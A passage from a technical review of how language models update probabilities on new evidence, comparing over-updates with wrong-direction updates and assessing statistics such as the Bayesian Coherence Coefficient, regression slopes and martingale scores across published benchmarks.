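| Mirror image | −1 | 1.15 | 10.2 |
| Five times too large | 5 | 2.36 | 0.06 |

After one piece of news, the extreme over-update is the worst answer. Even the correct answer has an expected loss of 0.68, because the outcome is uncertain. The mirror image adds 0.46 to this loss, and the extreme over-update adds 1.68, more than three times as much. In this example, any over-update with a ratio above about 2.8 has a higher expected loss than the mirror image. The answers rank in the same order under squared error.

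Loss and direction rank the errors differently because direction depends on which side of the prior an answer falls, while loss depends on how far the answer is from the correct posterior. The mirror image is 9.5 decibans from the correct posterior, and the extreme over-update is 19.1. A reversal with a ratio of −3 would be as far away as the over-update, and its expected loss would be 2.02, not much less than the over-update's 2.36.

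The prior also affects which error has the larger expected loss. In the bridge example, the reversed answer of 8% has a lower loss partly because it happens to be on the more likely side of 50%, since the bridge will probably open on time even after the bad news. Had the prior been 80%, the same news would have justified 92%. The reversed answer would then have an expected loss of 0.58, slightly more than the over-update's 0.53.

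Once there are 20 inspectors, the models' ranking changes. The model with a ratio of 5 is far too confident, but nearly always in the right answer, whereas the reversed model has become almost certain of the wrong one.

Lehner and Sadigh (1991), in *Reasoning under Uncertainty*, similarly found in simulations that answers can have a high loss and still point in the right direction. They generated random inference problems, added random errors to the probabilities, and applied Bayes' rule to the distorted numbers. When the errors were large, the resulting posteriors had a worse squared error than always answering 50%. But with four pieces of evidence and errors of that size, answers above 89% were about twice as common when the hypothesis was true as when it was false. Lehner and Sadigh concluded that squared error was misleading. That seems too strong, because squared error correctly measures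 the harm to someone who takes "95%" literally, though it misses the value of the same answer to someone who treats it as a modest sign that the hypothesis is true.

A model can also have a low loss even if its updates are the wrong size. In tests by Igoe and colleagues, the model with the lowest squared error made updates about 2.4 times as large as the outcomes justified.

### Certainty cannot be revised

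The argument that over-updates are the milder failure does not hold for updates to 0% or 100%. A credence of 100% has infinite log odds, and subtracting any finite amount of evidence leaves them infinite, so Bayes' rule can never lower it. For the same reason, Bayes' rule can never raise a credence of 0%. Cromwell's rule is the advice to reserve these two values for logical truths and falsehoods. Rescaling cannot correct such an update either, because dividing infinite log odds by five leaves them infinite, and we cannot tell from an answer of 100% whether the evidence behind it was worth 10 decibans or 100.

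Rounding can bring this about quickly. Suppose a model with a ratio of 5 reports its credence in whole percentages, and each report becomes the prior for the next update. If the first inspector predicts "on time", the credence drops from 20% to 0.1%, which the model reports as 0%, and no later inspector can change it. If the bridge will be late, the model gets stuck at 0% after the first prediction 25% of the time, and at some point about 31% of the time. A model that updates correctly would have dropped to 8% after that first prediction and later recovered. A reversed model can also get stuck, since four predictions of "late" in a row would take the mirror-image model to 0%. But the extreme over-updater gets stuck on much less evidence, and it loses the guarantee that it will eventually reach the truth.

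A language model can reread the whole conversation instead of applying Bayes' rule to its last number, so it can go from 100% to 60%, although that would be inconsistent with its earlier answer. An extreme answer is most dangerous in software that passes on the number and discards the evidence.

The forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* restricts submitted forecasts to between 2% and 98%. The version that calculates updates explicitly also adds 0.5 to each typicality score, which runs from 0 to 10, so that a score of zero cannot produce an infinite likelihood ratio. This limits the ratio to 21, or about 13 decibans. In one run, the system forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by a certain date. Its credence fell from 50% to 5% after one search, then rose to 65% on evidence of an executive order about the name.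 If the first search had taken it to 0%, no Bayesian update could have raised it again. The 98% limit adds only about 0.02 nats to the expected loss when the correct credence is 99.99%.

### Over-updates, reversals and bad bets

The harm also depends on which decisions rely on the credence. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, gives an example in which over-updating makes information harmful. An investment gains 20 if a hypothesis is true and loses 30 if it is false, so it is worth making only if the credence is above 60%. The prior is 50%. A test then either rules the hypothesis out or raises the correct credence to 56%, which is still too low to invest. Someone who instead raises their credence to 62.5%, an update ratio of 2, will invest and lose 1.9 on average each time. Without the test, they would not have invested and would have lost nothing.

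Someone who under-updates may also make a mistake, but only by failing to act on good news, which leaves them no worse off than if they had heard nothing. They can still do worse with a more informative test than with a less informative one. For example, a person who always moves half the required number of percentage points earns 5 on average from a test that leaves the correct credence at either 0% or 75%. A more informative test, which separates the 75% cases into 62.5% and 87.5%, earns them only 4.6, because in the 62.5% cases their credence does not reach the 60% needed to act.

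von Beringe and Whitmeyer extend the comparison to an opponent who is trying to cause losses. The opponent knows how the agent updates but not what evidence the agent has seen, and offers bets after the evidence arrives. Suppose the bet wins £1 if the bridge is late and loses £10 if it is on time. A model that has gone to 98% accepts, and it loses £5.29 on average because the true probability is 43%. The opponent can multiply the stakes by any amount, so there is no limit to the expected loss.

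An under-updater is safe from this. If it puts the chance of the bridge being late at 30%, it might accept a bet that wins £1 if the bridge is on time and loses £2 if it is late, which is a bad bet at the correct 43%. But the bet was good at the prior of 20%, and the under-updater also accepts it when there is no bad news, so it gains 40p on average across both cases. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer prove that any bet that hurts an under-updater after one signal helps it at least as much after another. They suggest that this safety may explain why people under-update so often.

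Their theorem gives no reason to prefer over-updates to reversals, because they show that, with two possible signals, an opponent can also exploit any agent whose credence crosses to the wrong side of the prior. The mirror-image model, at 8% after the bad news, would accept a bet that wins £1 if the bridge is on time and loses £8 if it is late, and it would lose £2.86 on average. Without the bad news, it would have given a delay a higher probability and refused the bet, so it has no gains to offset the loss. The theorem also doesn't distinguish a slight over-update from an extreme one, since the opponent can make up for a small error by raising the stakes. It is a good reason to prefer caution when someone might exploit a model's answers, but a weaker one when nobody is choosing the bets.

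### When distrust makes a reversal rational

So far, every reversal has been an error. But if a source is wrong more often than chance, a rational listener should move away from what it claims. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) derives how far. If a source is right with probability r and spreads its errors evenly over the other answers, the shift in log odds towards its answer should be

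log(r/(1 − r)) + log(number of possible answers − 1)

For a source that is right 30% of the time, this comes to −3.7 decibans on a yes-or-no question and +1.1 decibans on a question with four options. The listener should therefore move away from the source's answer on the yes-or-no question and towards it on the four-option question.

*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* treats the more common situation in which the listener is unsure whether to trust a source. The listener has been told how probable each signal is under each hypothesis, gives that description a probability τ (the degree of trust), and has an alternative theory in case it is false. A rational listener then applies Bayes' rule to a mixture:

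likelihood used = τ × stated likelihood + (1 − τ) × likelihood under the alternative theory

Suppose a newspaper is said to print a story about a lost supplier 60% of the time when a bridge will be late and 20% of the time when it will be on time. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a reader who fully trusts these figures would raise their credence that the bridge will be late from 20% to 43%. A reader with a τ of one half might suspect that the newspaper prints such stories 90% of the time whether or not the bridge will be late. The mixed likelihoods are then 75% and 55%, and the reader's credence rises to only 25%. If the reader instead suspects that a rival contractor plants the stories, mostly about projects that are going well, the alternative likelihoods might be 20% for a late bridge and 90% for one that is on time. The mixed likelihoods are then 40% and 55%, and the reader's credence falls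 to 15%. This would count as a wrong-direction update in a study that used the stated likelihoods as its reference.

When a reader doesn't fully trust the source, the rarity of a signal also affects how far they should update, which it doesn't under full trust. An earlier draft of *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* compares a text asking for money from a family member with one from an acquaintance. The family member sends such a text with probability 2/3 when in need and 1/3 otherwise, and the acquaintance with probability 0.0002 when in need and 0.0001 otherwise, so the likelihood ratio is 2 in both cases. If the reader allows a 1% prior chance that the sender is a scammer who would send the text regardless, the ratio falls only to 1.97 for the family member but to 1.01 for the acquaintance, because a scam explains such an unusual message far better than a real request does. A reader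 who starts at 50% that the person is in need should then move to 66% for the family member and stay at about 50% for the acquaintance.

Rational over-updating requires the opposite suspicion, that the signal reveals more than its source admits. If the reader thinks the newspaper might print the story about a punctual bridge only 2% of the time, the mixture is 60% against 11% and the credence rises to 58%. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* proves that an alternative theory in which the signals carry no information produces under-updating whatever the stated likelihoods are. By contrast, no single alternative theory makes a listener over-react to surprising signals under every description of the source. The proof assumes at least four possible states of the world. The contrast is weaker for a yes-or-no question, where a listener who suspects that the signals might be perfectly reliable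 will always over-update if nobody disputes which way each signal points.

Even then, distrust can justify only a limited over-update. With a τ of one half, the alternative that raises the credence most is a newspaper that always prints the story about a late bridge and never about a punctual one. The likelihood ratio is then 8 and the credence 67%. A credence of 98% would be justified only if the reader's trust in the stated likelihoods were no more than about 2%. The mirror image of the correct update, a credence of 8%, is much easier to justify because a reader who suspects a deliberate reversal can reach it with a τ as high as 38%.

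## Which statistics can tell the failures apart across many updates?

A study of language models usually measures hundreds or thousands of updates and summarizes them in one or two statistics. Some of these statistics come out the same for a model that updates in the wrong direction as for one that over-updates.

Accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's final answer is right, is the crudest statistic. In the bridge example the correct posterior is 43%, so the model should answer "on time". A model that over-updates to 69% answers "late" and is marked wrong, while one that reverses the update and drops to 8% answers "on time" and is marked right. Counting how often the evidence changes a model's answer is no better, since only the over-update changes it here. If the prior had been 80%, the correct posterior would have been 92% and the reversed update would have ended at 57%, so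 every update in the earlier table, from reversed to extreme, would have given the answer "late".

Averaging the update ratios has a different flaw, because opposite errors can cancel out. Suppose a model reads the same bad news about two bridges, each with a prior of 20%, and moves to 8% for one and 87% for the other, when the correct credence is 43% for both. The update ratios are −1 and 3, and their average is 1, the same as for a model that updates perfectly. The average credence, 47%, is also close to correct, though the model was badly wrong about both bridges. The simplest protection is to report the share of updates in each class next to the average.

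### Correlation and the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran and colleagues compare each update with the one that the model's own probabilities require. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation, across many updates, between

expected update = log likelihood ratio

observed update = log posterior odds − log prior odds

In one example, the hypotheses are novelists and the evidence is a taste in books. The prior is the probability that the model gives to "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is". The likelihood is the probability it gives to "subtle irony" after text that names Austen as the favourite and continues "I prefer reading". The posterior is the probability it gives to "Jane Austen" after the text has mentioned the taste for irony. The odds and likelihood ratios each compare two novelists.

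GPT-4o generated the test material, which covers ten categories, each with at least five hypotheses, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening conversations, some related to the subject and some not. This gave 6,460 comparisons per model. The models came from five families and had at most about 14 billion parameters. All were base models, trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants.

The coefficient was positive for every model and rose with model size (its correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.906). It also rose with scores on four of six standard benchmarks, including graduate-level science questions and hard mathematics. It tended to rise during the training of the Pythia models too, but the increase was not statistically significant.

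A high BCC means that larger expected updates go with larger observed ones, but it doesn't mean that the updates are the right size. A model scores 1 whether its update ratio is a constant 0.1 or a constant 5. Consistent reversal is easy to detect because it gives −1, but BCC can miss other reversals. If three pieces of evidence require shifts of 2, 4 and 6 decibans and the model shifts by −3, −1 and 1, the correlation is a perfect 1, although two of the three updates went the wrong way. The error shows up in the intercept of the fitted line, which is −5 decibans rather than 0.

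The BCC also depends on how strong the evidence is. If a model's updates are right on average but have random errors of about 5 decibans, the BCC is 0.71 when the expected updates are typically 5 decibans and 0.89 when they are typically 10. Imran and colleagues calculate the expected updates from each model's own probabilities, so a larger model that computes more extreme likelihood ratios could score higher even if its updates were just as noisy.

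*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* applies the BCC to repeated games. It reports that in early rounds, updates decoded from inside the network were much more coherent than the updates the models stated, and that coherence declined as the games went on. A falling correlation alone can't show whether updates have shrunk or become more erratic.

An earlier version of the study by Imran and colleagues found instead that larger models were less coherent. It used the Bayesian Coherence Error, the average squared difference between expected and observed updates. The later version explains what was wrong with this measure. A model that gives every token the same probability has expected and observed updates of zero, so its error is zero although it has learned nothing. Similarly, a model that should shift by 2 decibans but doesn't move has a squared error of 4, while one that should shift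 by 10 and shifts by 7 has a squared error of 9. Imran and colleagues suspect that Fluri and colleagues (2023) found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 because they also used an error-based measure.

The switch to correlation was justified, but it replaced a measure of how far updates were from the expected ones with a measure of how well the updates track the expected ones.

### Two slopes with opposite meanings

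The slope of observed on expected updates does depend on size. For a line through the origin it is

slope = sum of (expected × observed) / sum of (expected²)

The slope is an average of the update ratios, weighted by the square of each expected update. Nearly neutral evidence, which can produce extreme ratios such as the −13 in the power-cut example, therefore has almost no influence on it. If the update ratio is constant, the slope equals that ratio, so a slope below 1 indicates under-updating. Imran and colleagues found slopes below 1 in every model.

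In EDB-Bio, Igoe and colleagues' benchmark of biological hypotheses, a slope below 1 instead means over-updating. They sort a model's updates into five groups by size and direction. For each group, they compare the odds that the hypothesis turned out to be supported with the odds after near-zero updates, among cases with similar starting credences. They then fit a line with the model's updates on the horizontal axis and these differences in odds, in decibans, on the vertical axis. If a model's updates are twice as large as the outcomes justify, the slope is 0.5, and multiplying every update by 0.5 would correct them on average. Economists use the same convention when they regress forecast errors on forecast revisions. Their coefficient corresponds to this slope minus one, so a negative value means over-reaction.

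The two slopes are roughly what one gets by swapping the axes of a single graph, with outcomes standing in for the expected updates. The table shows what each would be for some hypothetical models, if the evidence points either way equally often and any noise is as large as the evidence:

| Model | Correlation | Slope of observed on expected | Slope of expected on observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every update | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
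| Halves every update | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Mirrors every update | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Update ratio is −1 half the time and 3 otherwise | 0.45 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Right on average, with noisy updates | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always right, but expected updates measured with noise | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1 |

The mixed model has a perfect slope in the first convention because its reversals and over-updates cancel. In the second convention, it appears to make every update five times too large, though half of them are reversed. In both cases, only the low correlation shows that no single multiplier describes the model.

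The last two rows show that noise flattens a line only if it affects the quantity on the horizontal axis. In the study by Imran and colleagues, noise in the expected updates could therefore pass for under-updating. In EDB-Bio, noise in the model's own updates could pass for over-updating. With ordinary least-squares lines this can be checked, because the two slopes multiply to the square of the correlation. The last column below applies this to the results of Imran and colleagues:

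| Model (billions of parameters) | BCC | Slope of observed on expected | Updates in the expected direction | Implied slope of expected on observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (0.14) | 0.477 | 0.351 | 64.4% | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 (1.61) | 0.595 | 0.329 | 67.9% | 1.08 |
| Pythia (12.00) | 0.681 | 0.396 | 73.7% | 1.17 |
| Falcon 3 (10.31) | 0.688 | 0.352 | 74.3% | 1.34 |
| Llama 3 (8.03) | 0.739 | 0.457 | 74.7% | 1.20 |
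| Qwen 2.5 (14.77) | 0.743 | 0.482 | 75.8% | 1.15 |

For the smallest GPT-2, both slopes are below 1, so the same data suggest under-updating in one convention and over-updating in the other. For the larger models, both conventions suggest under-updating. Qwen's typical update ratio would be 0.48 if all its scatter came from noise in its updates, and 1/1.15, or 0.87, if all of it came from noise in the expected updates. Under-updating therefore seems real in the larger models, provided the two kinds of noise are unrelated, but it may be much milder than the published slopes suggest. Imran and colleagues also found that the slope was lower when the evidence was less probable, and they think their long, improbable evidence sentences may partly explain the low slopes.

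Even in the best model, about a quarter of updates went the wrong way. That probably overstates the rate of serious reversals, because Imran and colleagues asked for some evidence that favoured several hypotheses or none. When the expected update is close to zero, whether the model's update has the right sign is largely a matter of chance.

Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, fit a slope of another kind:

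log posterior = α × (log prior + log evidence) + constant

The evidence term is a score assigned to each candidate answer from sources such as a verifier's rating. The formula accounted for about 76% of the variance in log-ratio terms, across 4,975 problems and models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. But α raises the prior and the evidence to the same power, so it can't show which of them the model underweighted. With an α of 0.5, a model starting at 20% would go to 46% after the bad news about the bridge. This is a slight over-update, because halving the log odds of the prior raises the credence more than halving the evidence lowers it. After equally strong good news, the model would make a wrong-direction update, rising to 22% when it should fall to 8%.

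### Distances from the correct posterior

Many studies report how far the model's answer is from the correct posterior. This distance is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the answer is too high or too low. If a model stays at 20% in the bridge example, its squared distance from 43% is the same as if it had jumped to 66%.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, used squared distance from the correct posterior to test a common instruction to count each source only once. The models read six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt disclosed how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other, so the exact posterior was known. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly in all 744 cases, and their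 mean squared distance rose by 0.044. Following it exactly would produce almost the same error, so they must have been close to the correct answer without the instruction. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction in only 165 cases, and its mean squared distance fell by 0.014.

The rule did harm because it discarded good evidence. If all six independent reports agree and the prior is 50%, the correct posterior is 98%, but counting each source once gives 78%. This is an under-update with a ratio of one third and a squared distance of 0.04. An over-update in the same case could reach at most 100%, a squared distance of only 0.0006. Over-updates near certainty therefore produce very small errors, whether measured in squared distance or percentage points.

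A second reference point can recover some information about direction. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain asked Llama 3.1 70B about its opponent's hand in two-player poker. They compared 1,084 answers with two posteriors, one based only on the cards and one that also used the opponent's bets, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. On average, the answers were closer to the cards-only posterior by 0.014, a small but statistically clear difference. This suggests that the model used the bets too little, but such averages can't separate under-updates from reversals, because both leave an answer closer to where it would have been without the evidence.

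The *information processing gap* is a distance with a theoretical basis. The economist Arnold Zellner showed in 1988 that Bayes' rule is the only updating rule that neither loses nor adds information, by a particular measure of information. As Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026) explain in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, the loss under any other rule equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reported posterior to the Bayesian one. For a yes-or-no question with reported posterior q and Bayesian posterior b, that is

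gap = q × ln(q/b) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − b))

The gap is zero only if q equals b. In the bridge example, it is 0.03 nats for the half-sized update, 0.14 for the doubled one, 0.31 for the mirror image and 0.76 for the extreme over-update to 98%. An over-update to 81% would have the same gap as the mirror image, so the gap can't distinguish over-updating from updating in the wrong direction either.

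The gap also penalizes false certainty surprisingly little. An answer of 100% has a gap of only 0.85 nats, although its expected log loss is infinite. The gap weights each outcome by its reported probability, so an answer of 100% puts no weight on the outcome in which it is wrong.

### Measures that need no reference posterior

A Bayesian does not expect new evidence to raise or lower a credence on average. Suppose newspapers print bad news about 60% of bridges that will be finished late and 20% of those that will be finished on time. If a bridge has a 20% prior probability of being late, there is a 28% chance of bad news, which would raise the credence to 43%, and a 72% chance of no bad news, which would lower it to 11%. The average of these two credences, weighted by their probabilities, equals the 20% prior. This is called the martingale property, and a researcher can test it without knowing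 the correct posterior for any question.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fit a line to many updates:

posterior − prior = M × prior + constant

The slope M is the martingale score, which should be zero for a Bayesian. A positive score means that high credences tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. A negative score means that credences tend to move towards the middle.

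The second test uses *excess movement*, which Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, take from the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin. For a yes-or-no question with credence p,

excess movement = average of 2 × (change in p)² − average fall in 2p(1 − p)

The first term is how much the credence moved, and the second is how much uncertainty the movement removed. For a Bayesian, the two are equal on average. Researchers usually take a positive difference (first minus second) as a sign of over-reaction and a negative one as a sign of entrenchment.

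To see how these tests treat each failure, suppose half the bridges have a prior of 20% and the newspapers behave as above. The other half have a prior of 80%, and their newspapers print good news at the corresponding rates. A model with a constant update ratio in log odds would then score as follows:

| Update ratio | Martingale score | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.27 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.12 | +0.04 |
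| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.02 | −0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.21 | +0.07 |

Reversed updates and over-updates have the same sign on both tests. A model that ignores all evidence passes both, because its beliefs never change. The martingale score can miss even more errors if they multiply the correct change in percentage points rather than in log odds. If correct changes average to zero at every prior, so do changes that are twice as large or exactly reversed, and M is zero for all of them. Failing either test is a useful sign that something is wrong, but identifying the error requires another measure.

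He and colleagues applied the score, M, to chains of reasoning by six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The questions concerned future events, contested opinions from an online forum and decisions on submitted research papers. A second model read the reasoning and estimated the credence at each step. When a single model reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 settings, averaging 0.04 for forecasts and 0.10 for the contested opinions. A score of 0.10 means that if two credences start 50 points apart, the gap between them grows by about 5 points in each step.

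This drift probably did harm in the forecasts, where settings with scores further from zero also had a higher squared error. It could be harmless where the first guess was too cautious and further reasoning rightly made the model more confident. The average score was similar whether the model was instructed to defend its initial view (0.082) or to challenge it (0.072), which casts some doubt on the score, since a measure of entrenchment should respond to such instructions.

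Measurement noise lowers the martingale score. If a prior is measured too high by chance, the next measurement will probably be lower, which looks like a drift back towards the middle. Akke and colleagues derive the resulting score for a perfect Bayesian:

M = −(noise variance) / (variance of true credences + noise variance)

With a typical error of 5 percentage points and true credences that typically vary by 20, the martingale score is −0.06, which is larger in magnitude than the average He and colleagues found for forecasts. Noise also inflates excess movement. In a simulation, Akke and colleagues added realistic reporting noise to a perfect Bayesian's credences and measured a martingale score of −0.035 and excess movement of 0.024, which together would have looked like over-reaction. Their correction uses the credence from one step earlier to cancel the noise. It brought both measures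 close to zero in the simulation, and they still found over-reaction in language models after applying it. He and colleagues made no such correction, but independent noise would have lowered their scores, so their positive scores are, if anything, too low.

### When departures from Bayes' rule give better answers

The BCC and the information processing gap can both use a reference built from the model's own prior and likelihoods. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke et al., 2026) used the gap to compare several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic that often led to better performance on later tasks than exact Bayesian computation did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic beliefs about the world are wrong, so exact Bayesian updating from them gives poor answers.

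This can happen when a model overstates its likelihood ratio. In the earlier example, where the model gives a ratio of 4 instead of 2, the answer consistent with that ratio is 63% and has a gap of zero. The correct answer, 46%, has a gap of 0.06 nats, but the expected log loss of the 63% answer happens to be higher by the same amount. A study that ranked the two answers by gap would therefore rank the wrong one first.

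*Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* gives a more general reason to expect this. It argues that Bayesian inference is the best strategy for prompts like those in the training data, but generally not for unfamiliar ones, where its assumptions no longer hold.

Some apparent under-updating may therefore be sensible. Imran and colleagues found slopes below 1, which means that models moved less than their own likelihoods required, but moving less was right if those likelihoods were too extreme. Similarly, the inflated or wrong-signed ratios in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* could make a good update look too small or reversed.

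A departure from a reference built from the model's own probabilities is therefore better called an inconsistency until outcomes or an exact posterior show which number was wrong. Many of these inconsistencies are still mistakes. Filbry and colleagues checked models against both their own probabilities and an exact formula, and found that without step-by-step reasoning the models matched neither reliably.

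## When do models move in the wrong direction?

Language models often move in the wrong direction on a single piece of evidence, but they seldom do so on average. Even the best base model that Imran and colleagues tested moved the wrong way on about a quarter of its updates, though its updates tracked the evidence overall. A model that occasionally moves the wrong way usually still approaches the truth as evidence accumulates, but one that does so on average moves away from it. Random variation in a model's answers can reverse many single updates but cancels out over hundreds of them, so wrong-direction movement on average tends to have other causes.

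### Reversals on single items

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) gives the most direct count of wrong-direction updates in chatbots. Each test item has a short scene, a statement about it and two extra sentences that a person wrote, one to make the statement more likely and one to make it less likely. For example, wet ground and passers-by with umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should weaken that conclusion. Jhang asked how likely the statement was, as a percentage, before and after each extra sentence, in separate chats. The items specify only which way the estimate should move, so they can't show whether an update was too large or too small.

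Jhang tested 15 combinations of a model and a way of running it. In all 15 the average update went the right way, by 16 to 29 percentage points. The table shows seven of them:

| Model | Average movement in the right direction (points) | Updates with no movement | Updates in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 20.0 | 29.2% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 19.6% | 14.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 9.2% | 16.3% |
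| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 8.3% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 7.5% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning effort | 26.6 | 13.3% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | 28.3 | 10.4% | 5.0% |

Xing4.0, an open model with 29 billion parameters, had the highest rate of reversals of all 15 models, at 24.8%. The two smallest models in the table also ignored evidence most often. They gave the same probability as before in 16% to 29% of cases, depending on whether the sentence should have raised or lowered it, compared with 7% to 15% for the other five.

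These rates probably overstate how often the models mistake the direction of evidence, because some of the labels are doubtful. People who checked the dataset for its creators judged 8.9% of the weakening sentences to be strengthening ones. On a few items, 12 or 13 of Jhang's 15 setups reversed together, which suggests a problem with the label more than with the models. Other items allow two readings. In one, a guitarist being on a stage is labeled as evidence of a short practice before a concert. Qwen3.5-4B cut the probability of a practice from 95% to 10%, apparently because someone playing on a stage is more likely to be in the middle of the concert. For the strongest models, which reversed 5% to 9% of updates, doubtful labels alone might explain most of the reversals.

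### How noise reverses a correct update

The smaller models are also less consistent. When Jhang gave a model the same prompt twice, the two answers differed by an average of 9.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 7.7 points for OLMo-2 and 2.3 points for GPT-6.1 Sol.

A measured update is also the difference between two answers, so it contains the same error. If the errors follow a bell curve, an average difference of 9.6 points corresponds to a standard deviation of 12 points. A correct update of 10 points would then look like a reversal 20% of the time, and one of 5 points would do so 34% of the time. For GPT-6.1 Sol, these figures are below 0.1% and about 4%. Many of the observed reversals are small enough that they could come from this error. Across the 15 setups, the share of reversals that were 10 points or less ranged from 45% to 77%, so a tolerance band based on repeated answers would leave many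 of the small models' reversals unclassified.

The sentence pairs offer another check because both sentences in a pair share one prior. If that prior is too high by chance, a strengthening sentence will seem to lower the probability, even though the answer after it is still higher than the answer after the weakening sentence. In 54% to 84% of reversals, the two posteriors were in the right order or tied. Noise in the prior would produce this pattern, but so would a model that lowers its answer after reading any extra sentence.

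The share of reversals also depends on the answer format. Jhang had the models give five estimates with weights and took the weighted average, which allows much finer answers than a single round number. Updates with no movement almost disappeared, turning into either movements in the right direction or reversals. The share of reversals therefore rose from 16% to about 40% for OLMo-2 and from 15% to 29% for Qwen3-8B, but hardly changed for GPT-6.1 Sol. Rounding had apparently hidden how weakly the small models' answers followed the evidence.

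Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, show how much information about direction can be lost by subtracting one rating from another. Their benchmark, EvolveCast, has 1,613 pairs of a yes-or-no forecasting question and a news article. It compares the model's update with the change in the combined forecast of users on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The model rates the event's likelihood from 1 to 10, once without the article and once with it, and the difference counts as "up", "down" or "still". In a second version, the model states directly whether the article should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged.

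The models matched the crowd's direction much more often when asked for a direction outright than when their direction was calculated by subtraction. For a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the share of matches rose from 34% by subtraction to 49% when asked. For a similar Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, it rose from 35% to 47%.

If a model agrees with the crowd 34% of the time, the other 66% can include cases where the model stayed still while the crowd moved, as well as cases where it moved the opposite way. A model can appear to stay still because a ten-step scale can't show a rise from 60% to 65%. The crowd's change is also an imperfect reference for a single article, because it reflects everything forecasters learned between the date of the question and the date of the article, while the model sees only the article.

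The gap between the two methods suggests that a model can identify which way the news should move a forecast and still produce two numbers that differ in the wrong direction. Asking for the direction outright is therefore an easy but rough check on an apparent reversal. Random guessing among the three labels would match a third of the time, and the two larger models often answered "still", which may explain some of their matches above that rate. When the models received all the articles since the question's date instead of one, the Llama model's agreement fell from 49% to 44%. The Qwen model's wrong "up" answers on questions where the crowd had not moved rose from 221 to 278, though these errors are spurious updates rather than reversals.

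### Resistance to unwelcome evidence

A model may also identify the right direction but fail to act on it. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests models for confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for a belief more readily than evidence against it. Its program generates conversations about things with made-up names, such as Kitylu, so that a model can't rely on facts from its training. Each conversation begins with general rules that allow exceptions, then adds facts one at a time. After each fact, the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" when asked whether a conclusion follows. The program works out the correct answer from the rules.

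When GPT-5.1 had just answered "yes", it was right 97% of the time if the next fact supported the conclusion and 3.5% of the time if the next fact overturned it. The gap was statistically significant in 17 of the 19 combinations of model and task that Sadhu and colleagues analysed, though it was often much smaller. In a second task, where the members of a category inherit its properties, GPT-5.1's gap was 25 points instead of 94.

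These failures to revise an answer don't show that a belief moved the wrong way. A model that keeps answering "yes" after contrary evidence may have dropped from 95% to 60% confidence, stayed at 95% or become more confident. With only three possible answers to choose from, it would respond the same way in each case. The gap may not require a preference for agreeable evidence either. "Yes" is still correct after a supporting fact, so a model that repeated its last answer would score 100% on supporting facts and 0% on contrary ones.

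Some of the models recognised the contrary evidence. GPT-5-mini classified the new fact as weakening the conclusion in 95% of such cases but gave the right answer about the conclusion in only 20%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85% and 15%. This recognition depended on the order of the questions. The models normally answered the question about the conclusion first. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of the fact first, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy on that question fell from 97% to 26%. When Qwen3-32B could reason at length before answering, its gap between supporting and contrary facts fell from 67 points to 1, which looks more like a failure to work through the consequences than reluctance to give up a belief.

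### Misread evidence

When a model with steady answers makes a large reversal, the most likely cause is that it misread the evidence. In work by Sadhu and colleagues, some of the new facts presented after a conclusion had already failed sounded negative but had no bearing on it. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 84% of these facts as weakening the conclusion. It seems to have reacted to the negative words regardless of what they applied to. The correct response was no change, but the same error would cause a reversal whenever a negative sentence supports a hypothesis, as "the supplier has not recovered" supports a late opening of the bridge.

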